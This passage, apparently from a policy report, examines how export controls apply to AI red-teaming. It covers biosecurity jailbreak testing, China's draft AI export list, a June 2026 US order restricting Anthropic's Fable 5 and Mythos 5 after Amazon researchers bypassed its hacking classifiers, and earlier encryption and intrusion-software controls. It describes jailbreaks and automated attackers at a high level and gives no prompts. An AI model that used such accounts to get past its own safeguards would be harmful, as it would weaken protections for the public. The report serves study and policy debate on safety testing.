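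The European rules, however, restrict sharing with foreign colleagues less. In general, the EU and Britain treat a transfer as an export when the material leaves their territory, whether on a laptop or by e-mail. They have no general equivalent of the deemed export, although both restrict some help given within their territory that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The Munich team could normally show its code to a Brazilian student at the next desk. If the student later downloaded the code in Brazil, that would be an export under all three systems, and the exporter would need a licence if the code were controlled.

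The EU regulation has another catch-all for unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious human-rights violations. These are products specially designed to monitor people covertly through their data. Alignment training that makes a chatbot refuse political questions is censorship, but it doesn't obviously fit that description.

### Biosecurity testing

Export controls already affect AI safety work when the people testing a model handle information that is controlled for other reasons. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes this problem for companies that check whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers may ask a model to design pathogen sequences, draft laboratory protocols or plan how to obtain dangerous material. They also try jailbreaks to see how easily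 someone could bypass the safeguards. The prompts, answers and final report can all contain controlled information.

The university project could run into this without changing its method if its attacker got a chatbot to explain how to produce ricin, a toxin whose production technology is export-controlled. An answer that repeats a public web page is probably exempt. But a model can also combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and giving them to one user doesn't count as publishing them. The team would presumably leave such instructions out of its paper, so it couldn't rely on the exclusion for fundamental research either. Showing them to the Brazilian student could then be a deemed export of technology that is on the list.

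Somebody would first have to decide whether export controls covered the answer, which can take an expert hours for a single item, according to Just Security. The decision also depends on who will see the answer. Under the dual-use rules, certain biological technologies can go without a licence to members of the Australia Group, 43 countries that co-operate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Canada is a member and Brazil is not, so a Canadian student might be able to read an answer that the Brazilian student could not.

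The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department administers, set stricter rules for information with a military character, such as how to turn anthrax spores into a weapon. They require permission for virtually every transfer of controlled technical data to a foreign person. Their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude biological agents, so the Canadian student would also have to wait for approval.

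The main practical problem is delay. Bloomfield and colleagues report that a first licence can take a month or more, but competition pushes AI companies to finish testing within weeks. A company can hold back its model, restrict the testing to Americans or risk a penalty. Restricting the testing would exclude the many leading biosecurity specialists who are foreign nationals, and only a few outside groups do this work. The article cites a paper in *Science*, by researchers at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and Britain, that exposed weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders and helped to fix them.

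A separate rule forbids US persons, anywhere in the world, from giving support that they know "may assist or benefit" work on biological weapons. Read literally, it might seem to cover a researcher who persuades a model to describe how to modify a pathogen. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not apply to tests done in good faith, but they want the government to confirm this because the penalties include prison.

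The article rests mainly on legal reasoning and hypothetical cases. It doesn't identify any company that the government has punished or count the tests that companies have cut short. OpenAI provided some evidence from industry in an October 2025 submission to the White House, which called export controls one of the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI has an interest in lighter rules, but this request concerned only testing.

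Companies can reduce the delay. Both agencies can issue licences that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people, so a laboratory with a stable team need not apply before every test. For staff who use unreleased models, Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already have. These involve logging what people ask the model, screening staff, limiting access and auditing regularly. Such a plan would also suit the university team, although it would be a lot of administration for three people.

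The same rules give companies a reason to test their models. Just Security argues that when a chatbot gives controlled information to a foreign user, the company that runs it is probably the exporter. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be liable even if the user had tricked the model with a jailbreak. The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information that probably counted as controlled military data in at least one category. Nobody built anything to check whether the information was accurate, so the result doesn't show how much it would help an army.

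Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the controls but make testing easier. They want the agencies to issue guidance and set guaranteed response times for licence requests. They also propose a narrow exception that would let approved organisations work with foreign specialists from low-risk countries, provided the organisations screen staff, keep records and accept audits. The exception would suit a large AI company better than a small academic group, which might not have the staff to qualify.

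### China's draft list

China has proposed controls that come closer to covering red-teaming than the rescinded American entry did. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that are banned from export or need an export licence. Of these, 23 concern AI and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The comment period ran until 15 November.

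Two of the entries deal with cyber-attacks. Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) reports that China would ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code. 新华网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry interview, reports that AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would go on the restricted list. The ministry's spokesperson said criminals or other non-state groups could use malicious-code technology to attack critical infrastructure, and the controls should help keep AI under human control.

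Neither entry mentions alignment, nor do the other entries that the ministry and the press have described. But vulnerability discovery is very close to what red-teamers do. The attacker in the test case searches for weaknesses in AI assistants. If the team worked in Shanghai, whether this counted as vulnerability discovery would depend on the detailed wording and on how officials applied it to AI systems as opposed to ordinary software. An attacker trained to make other models write malware, which was one of the goals in Padmakumar and colleagues' experiment, might even come close to falling under the prohibited entry.

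The entries for large models and agents rely more on measurements. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), published in the magazine *Southern Window*, lists the main thresholds. Meeting any one condition in a row of this table would be enough to restrict the technology.

| Technology | Conditions for restriction |
|---|---|
| Large models | At least 10²⁶ training operations; at least 2 trillion parameters; or a place among the world's ten most capable models |
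| Agents | Planning a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the task and 90% success on subtasks; co-ordinating at least 60 agents at once, within set limits on time and consistency; or using at least 200 outside tools, with 90% accuracy in choosing them and 90% success in combining three or more |

The computing threshold is the same as in the rescinded US entry, and the 8-billion-parameter attacker would again fall far below it. The agent thresholds are less demanding than they may look. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each of 20 subtasks would complete all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The planning condition does not depend on a system's purpose, so both an automated red-teaming system that plans long attacks and an agent that books business trips could meet it.

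A separate rule for agents that make fast decisions applies only when an agent meets several conditions at once, including beating 90% of people on standard game tests. The magazine suggests the rule might affect the technology behind programs that play *StarCraft II*. The draft would also prohibit exports of models trained on what China classes as core national data, and of high-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or sensitive government work. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions voiceprint recognition among the restricted technologies.

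The draft would not control technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks among the world's top ten models, according to the magazine, but the controls would not cover it because its developer has already published the weights. They would cover ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters and closed weights.

The draft treats a first release differently from material that is already public. Making a restricted AI technology open-source would count as an export, but the ministry says it would qualify for simplified measures such as automatic licences, as would joint research that uses foreign resources. This helps researchers who want to publish a restricted technology, but presumably not a prohibited one, since exporters can't apply for a licence for those.

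Companies could also keep selling access to their models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposals would not cover use through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but would cover installing a restricted model overseas. Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, so the draft is milder than some companies may have feared. Under the draft, a foreign user could still query a restricted Chinese model, and perhaps jailbreak it, without anyone exporting the technology.

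One part of the announcement is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take ownership or control of the company that holds it. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Exporters must state who will receive the technology, what it is for and roughly what it is worth. The requirement also covers deals that were unfinished when it began, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. None of the stated triggers depends on a researcher's nationality, so the Shanghai team would not have to register simply because a Brazilian student had read its code in the laboratory. The team would have to register before licensing the unpublished attacker to a company in São Paulo if the attacker matched one of the draft entries.

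## What happened when a red-teaming result led to an export control in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest Claude models. Officials acted after researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide, and the government withdrew the order 18 days later. The order applied to the models and not to the research, but people who test AI systems now have to consider that reporting a flaw could lead to an export control.

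### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations for defending computer systems, and released Fable 5 for general use with much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block what look like requests for help with hacking or answers that provide it.

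Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of pre-launch red-teaming by the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely.

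Amazon's researchers found a narrower flaw within days. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told the company. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies, were a concern.

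At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, says officials heard that researchers at several of these companies had also broken through the safeguards. Anthropic, however, understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

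The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The two sides' accounts could both be largely true, since Anthropic didn't think it had much to fix.

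At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an "is-informed letter" from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that a specific export now needs a licence. The requirement covered access to either model by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

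Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on military use of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials were unhappy that Anthropic had widened access to an earlier Mythos model, including to a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of links to China. Sacks denied that the export control was connected to the Pentagon dispute. Still, the officials who received the jailbreak report were already considering controls, and a similar report about another company's model might not have led to one.

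### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. On 12 June it said that the technique had turned up a few minor, known software flaws. After two weeks of testing, it reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement hadn't mentioned. Every other model the company tested could do this too.

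Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Moussouris explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers tested the models on open-source code with known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. The experiment therefore didn't show Fable finding unknown flaws in software that people use. Moussouris thought the model had done ordinary defensive work, and that any attempt to stop it from doing such work would make it worse at defence.

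Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter. The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but said they are "not uniquely good at these tasks".

These arguments concern what the jailbreak produced, but officials seem to have worried more about what else the safeguards were blocking. Anthropic had said that the hacking skills of its Mythos models were too dangerous for general release, and an administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. If that is right, a harmless bypass could still be a warning that someone will find a wider one, and knowing that GPT-5.5 could have found the same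 flaws isn't very reassuring.

Anthropic replied that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for now, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. It relied on making jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop, and on monitoring to catch the rest. The public evidence supports Anthropic about this flaw, but it is less clear how much risk a wider jailbreak would have posed. The government published no technical assessment with its order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said this was the job of another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

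### How the order ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that the company had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

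Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. If Anthropic's figure is right, that was too pessimistic. But the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the prediction that a fix would hurt defenders was at least partly correct.

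The order also cut off some of Anthropic's staff from the models. Lutnick's first letter applied to foreign employees even inside the United States, under the deemed-export rule. Axios reports that many of the company's foreign-born workers need access to its models. Those who were foreign nationals lost Mythos 5 for two weeks and presumably had to wait until 30 June for Fable 5, which the exemptions did not cover. Anthropic was developing the improved safeguards during the same period, so the order may well have kept some of its researchers from testing the fix the government wanted.

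| What or who | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, for Anthropic's foreign staff | Licence needed | Exempt | No licence needed |
| Mythos 5, for foreign staff of approved partners | Licence needed | Exempt | No licence needed |
| Mythos 5, for other foreign nationals | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| Fable 5, for any foreign national | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence needed |
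| Anthropic's other models | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Amazon's research and report | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### The legal grounds

The Commerce Department sends is-informed letters fairly regularly, mostly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It doesn't publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the letters usually concern particular buyers. A letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

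Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

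The law firm doubts that these provisions reach as far as the order did. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, but Lutnick's letter appeared to treat the model itself as the controlled item. Controlled technology must also be "required" for some item, and Lutnick didn't identify one for the models.

The bureau's power over remote access was also in doubt. People who use Fable 5 send text to Anthropic's computers and receive text back, but never hold the weights or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters thought the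 bureau lacked that power.

The order was also much broader than the danger Lutnick described. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which the department used it to restrict every foreign person. But the firm accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

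An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that Lutnick's letter targeted the models themselves and specified no controlled information that they might produce. The government might have had a better case if it had focused on answers that contained such information. The bureau has also said that potential access to information doesn't count as releasing it. The order could also be challenged on free speech grounds, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

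Some export lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the government's case, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. This justifies acting quickly better than it justifies applying the order to Canadians and Anthropic's own engineers. But Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries on its own, so a narrower order might have changed very little.

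Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reports. In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, the company argued among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export-control statute. It dropped the case once access returned, so the court never ruled on whether a model can be a controlled item or whether using one remotely is an export. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that "this case was never just about Legion". The government could try the same approach again, and Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

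### Will researchers still report flaws?

Amazon's researchers didn't need a licence to find the flaw or write it up, and the order didn't stop Moussouris from discussing their report in public. But it hindered further research, because outside testers couldn't check the finding on Fable 5 while the model was offline. Even if Anthropic had kept it available to Americans, a tester in London or a foreign doctoral student in Boston would have needed a licence to use it.

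A researcher who reports a flaw usually expects the developer to fix it, dispute it or ignore it. After June, researchers also have to consider that a report might lead to everyone, including themselves, losing access to the product. This could make some of them keep quiet, especially if they are foreign nationals or depend on the developer for early access to its models. A three-person academic group would have more to lose than Amazon, which could withstand the embarrassment. One of Amazon's engineers told Herrera and Nolan that employees joked about the company having "snitched" on Anthropic, while others were sorry they had never had the chance to use Fable 5.

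Developers might also become less willing to share reports with independent experts. According to an anonymous source whom Kahn quotes from Axios, Anthropic's decision to ask Moussouris for a second opinion may have made matters worse because the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". The claim rests on that one source, though, and officials' main criticism was that Anthropic had dismissed the finding when it should have fixed the flaw or paused access.

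Moussouris and the signatories of the open letter worried mainly that defenders would lose good tools. The argument that people will stop reporting flaws is mostly an inference from incentives, though Moussouris has relevant experience. She spent years renegotiating an international control on hacking software whose wording had accidentally covered the reporting of flaws.

Other researchers have the opposite complaint, that developers can ignore reports too easily. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he and other researchers say that developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetables for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave isn't defending the June order, but it gave Anthropic an unusually strong reason to act.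 The company considered Amazon's finding borderline at worst, yet it had a new classifier in place within 18 days. A tester could reasonably conclude that careful work gets results when a government takes an interest.

The fix probably wasn't enough by itself to end the order, since Lutnick's second letter also mentioned Anthropic's promise to co-operate on future releases. The order gave developers a reason to look for flaws in their models before someone else reports them to Washington, and it gave competitors a reason to look for them too. Axios doesn't identify the five or more other companies that called officials, so there is no way to tell whether any of them stood to gain. But if a jailbreak report can take a rival's best model off the market, officials will need to check such reports carefully before acting on them.

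Reporting to the developer first, as Amazon did, still seems sensible. A researcher can also reduce the risk of overreaction by running the same test on other models and including the results. Anthropic made that comparison, but the order had been in force for more than two weeks when the company published the full results.

### What Anthropic promised

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks that help with hacking. It said it would create a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are using against power grids or banks, it promised to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed their severity. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share new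 safeguards for independent testing. It set no deadline for handling less serious reports, so Gleave's complaint about timetables still applies to most reports.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic calls its published version an early draft. The rating runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) and depends on four things:

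- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could obtain the technique

If a jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, it is rated 0 and scoring stops. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then would have scored highly, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

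Going by Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's finding would probably also score 0, because weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale might therefore have helped Anthropic make its case in June, but it might not have persuaded officials who were thinking about what a later, broader jailbreak could make available. Raters can raise a score in special cases, such as when a flaw will take a long time to fix, but they can never lower it. If developers rate jailbreaks of their own models, researchers will probably keep disputing the results.

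Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the proposal a welcome and significant development and compares it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

Government access to models before release is still mostly voluntary. An executive order of 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, told agencies to set up a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Officials can then help choose trusted partners for early access. According to TIMEWELL (2026), OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.6 Sol, briefing the government on what the model could do before first releasing it as a limited preview. One person familiar with the June events described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

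Members of Congress from both parties have questioned this approach. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler told the committee to expect more rules on the release of frontier models, but said more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security. Mayer Brown suggests the bureau could publish a temporary control-list entry with technical thresholds, so every developer would know which models concern the government. Anthropic wants legislation that applies equally to all the leading developers. No known published US rule specifies how serious a jailbreak must be before the government can restrict a model because of it.

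## What happened when dual-use rules were applied to encryption and hacking tools?

The US government has debated controls on research before, first over encryption and then over hacking tools. Each time, officials started with a broad control that covered researchers as well as the people they were worried about, and narrowed it after years of complaints from academics and industry. Published work ended up largely free of control in both cases, though the courts never finally decided whether the law required that.

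### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies listed it as a munition, and American exporters needed a State Department licence under the same rules as arms dealers. A State Department official explained that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets hide information. The government was therefore restricting a defensive tool because it protected information too well.

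Officials generally allowed the export of commercial products with 40-bit keys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, which a well-equipped agency could try one by one. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 56-bit keys in the US government's standard for unclassified data took 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as long to search.

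Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a fixed-size output that is very hard to reverse. He thought the distinction was absurd, and wrote a program called Snuffle to show how to build an encryption system around a hash function. Snuffle took up fewer than four printed pages, and couldn't encrypt anything by itself because it left out the hash function. Bernstein wanted to publish a paper, the source code and instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three. After he sued in 1995, it said the rules didn't restrict the paper.

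Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that its rules covered four of his five programs. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. The engineer Phil Karn had received a similar answer about a book and a diskette with the same code. Foreign intelligence services could have got round this distinction by typing the printed code into a computer.

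### What the courts held

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges sided with Bernstein, finding that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can make a computer do something. The majority replied that speech doesn't lose its protection because it has a practical function, and pointed out that "computers will soon be able to respond directly to spoken commands". This reasoning also applies to jailbreaks, many of which are a few paragraphs of ordinary English that get a machine to do something.

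The majority objected mainly to how the licensing worked. A rule requiring permission to speak is a "prior restraint", and American courts start from a strong presumption against it. Under earlier Supreme Court decisions, a licensing system for speech needs a short, fixed deadline and prompt review by a court, and the censor may also have to go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules let officials refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and the applicant couldn't challenge the final decision in court.

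The majority called its ruling narrow. It didn't hold that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code, the version of a program that a computer runs directly. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought that exporting encryption code is closer to supplying a tool than to speaking, because most people who export it want to keep messages secret, not discuss the code. His argument is weak against Bernstein's incomplete program but better against a finished product.

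The ruling is weaker as a precedent than its fame suggests, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The Commerce Department then changed its rules, and the case went back for reconsideration.

The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is therefore the safer precedent. That court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it said judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. National security can outweigh free speech if the government shows that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would directly reduce them. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules met this test.

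Bernstein also challenged the newer rules. According to his press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003), a government lawyer told the court that officials didn't want researchers "sending us an e-mail every time they change something in an algorithm". The judge relied on such assurances to dismiss the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.

### How the rules loosened

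Commercial pressure probably did at least as much as the lawsuits to loosen the export rules. Software companies complained that they couldn't sensibly make one product for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else while foreign competitors sold strong encryption. For a time the Clinton administration offered to let companies export stronger products if they built in "key recovery", a way for someone other than the user to unlock the data, so that the police could get at it. Business and privacy groups disliked the idea, and the administration gradually gave it up.

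| Date | What companies and researchers could export |
|---|---|
| Before late 1996 | Generally products with 40-bit keys, with some exceptions such as banking |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit products if the maker agreed to develop key recovery within two years; any key length if the product already had it |
| 1998 | 56-bit products to nearly all countries after one review, with no promise about key recovery |
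| January 2000 | Any key length to non-government customers, usually after a review; open-source code without a review |
| October 2000 | Simpler rules for 23 countries, including EU members, with government customers there treated like any others |

In late 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which turned it from a munition into a dual-use item. Bernstein and Junger both still needed licences. The important change for researchers came with the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which let anyone post open-source encryption code after e-mailing the government a copy or the web address. The bureau added that posting code for anyone to download would not by itself count as knowingly exporting it to a banned country.

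In little more than three years, the limit on encryption key length rose from 40 bits to 56 and then largely disappeared. A control on AI attackers that relied on a measure such as model size or success rate might go out of date just as quickly.

The current regulation, BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, puts publicly available encryption source code outside export control. The developer has to notify the government by e-mail only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means secret or home-made methods that no standards body has adopted. Most open-source projects use published standards and so don't have to send a notice, according to guidance from the Linux Foundation.

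Encryption that isn't public can still need a licence. Officials reviewing an application still ask whether the export is consistent with national security and foreign policy interests, a standard the Ninth Circuit had called "little better than no constraint at all". The government has kept its broad discretion but no longer uses it against published code.

### The control on "intrusion software"

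In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools connected with "intrusion software". They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to governments that use it against activists and dissidents. *Problematic Wassenaar Definitions* (Sean, 2015), a post for the security company F-Secure, sets out the two parts of the definition. The software must be designed or modified to evade monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also take or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside.

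The agreement controlled the systems used to create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, so it did not affect people who carried an infected phone across a border. It did affect researchers who study exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), because an unpublished explanation of how to write one could count as controlled technology.

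Security researchers need exploits for much the same reason that attackers do. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, says in Engadget's *Weaponizing code* (2015) that "exploits are proofs of vulnerabilities", and without a working exploit he and his colleagues can't show that a flaw exists. Companies also hire testers to break into their networks with the tools that criminals use. In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) supported the aim of protecting dissidents but thought the definitions covered almost all the basic components of security research.

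Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, traces the problem to the decision to describe software by what it does and ignore what it is for. Export officials like technical descriptions because they can apply them without guessing at motives. This works well enough for a machine tool with a measurable precision, but spyware and a security test can do the same things to a computer and differ only in whether the owner agreed.

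Motherboard reported that Bratus and colleagues suggested controlling software that secretly steals sensitive information from a target. This is closer to the real concern, although a bank might need such software to test whether its staff would notice a theft.

Privacy International supported surveillance controls, but its *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* also warns that broad wording can catch products nobody meant to control. The campaign group later added that talks with the drafters had answered some of its questions.

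### From the 2015 proposal to a workable rule

The dispute became much more intense in May 2015, when the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to put the control into US law, as SC Media reported. Companies would have needed a licence to export to any country except Canada. The bureau would normally have refused one for tools that supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't know about.

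Bratus (2015) told the bureau that the proposal was "overbroad, vague", that it would directly affect his own research, and that the bureau's published answers to common questions hadn't solved the problem. The bureau received nearly 300 comments on the proposal, many of them hostile, and did not put it into force. In 2016 the United States asked the other members to renegotiate. Microsoft's *Rethinking "Intrusion Software" Control and Regulation* (2016) contributed to the discussion before the new technical talks.

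One of the control's worst features was that it hindered private reporting of security flaws. A researcher in Boston who found a flaw in a German company's product might need a licence to send the company the technical details. Posting the same details on a website needed no licence, so the law favoured publication, which gave the company no time to protect its customers.

Wassenaar's members dealt with this in December 2017 by exempting technology shared for "vulnerability disclosure" (working with the people responsible for fixing a flaw) and "cyber incident response" (exchanging information needed to deal with an attack). They also narrowed the control on tools by changing its wording from operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control" of it. Katie Moussouris, the expert Anthropic consulted in June, helped negotiate these changes.

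The bureau issued a new US rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. Its licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, lets people send most of the controlled tools to most countries without applying for a licence. It does not cover embargoed countries or, apart from a few cases, government users in a longer list of countries that includes China and Russia. Private users in China and Russia can still receive material for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

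The exception also doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without the system owner's permission. This makes the rule depend on intended use, which the 2013 definition had tried to avoid. The rule seems workable, but it came more than eight years after the original agreement, and AI developers can replace several generations of models in that time.

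### How much did researchers lose?

The best evidence of harm comes from the encryption years, because researchers described it in sworn statements for Bernstein's case. These witnesses wanted the rules abolished, but they described particular events. Junger said he had held back some of his work for fear of breaking the arms-export rules. Another witness reported that the government had found him in violation for posting an encryption program online. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the e-mail encryption program PGP, had faced a criminal investigation. The Ninth Circuit also cited a 1996 National Research Council report in which companies said they avoided criticising the licensing process because they depended on the officials who ran it.

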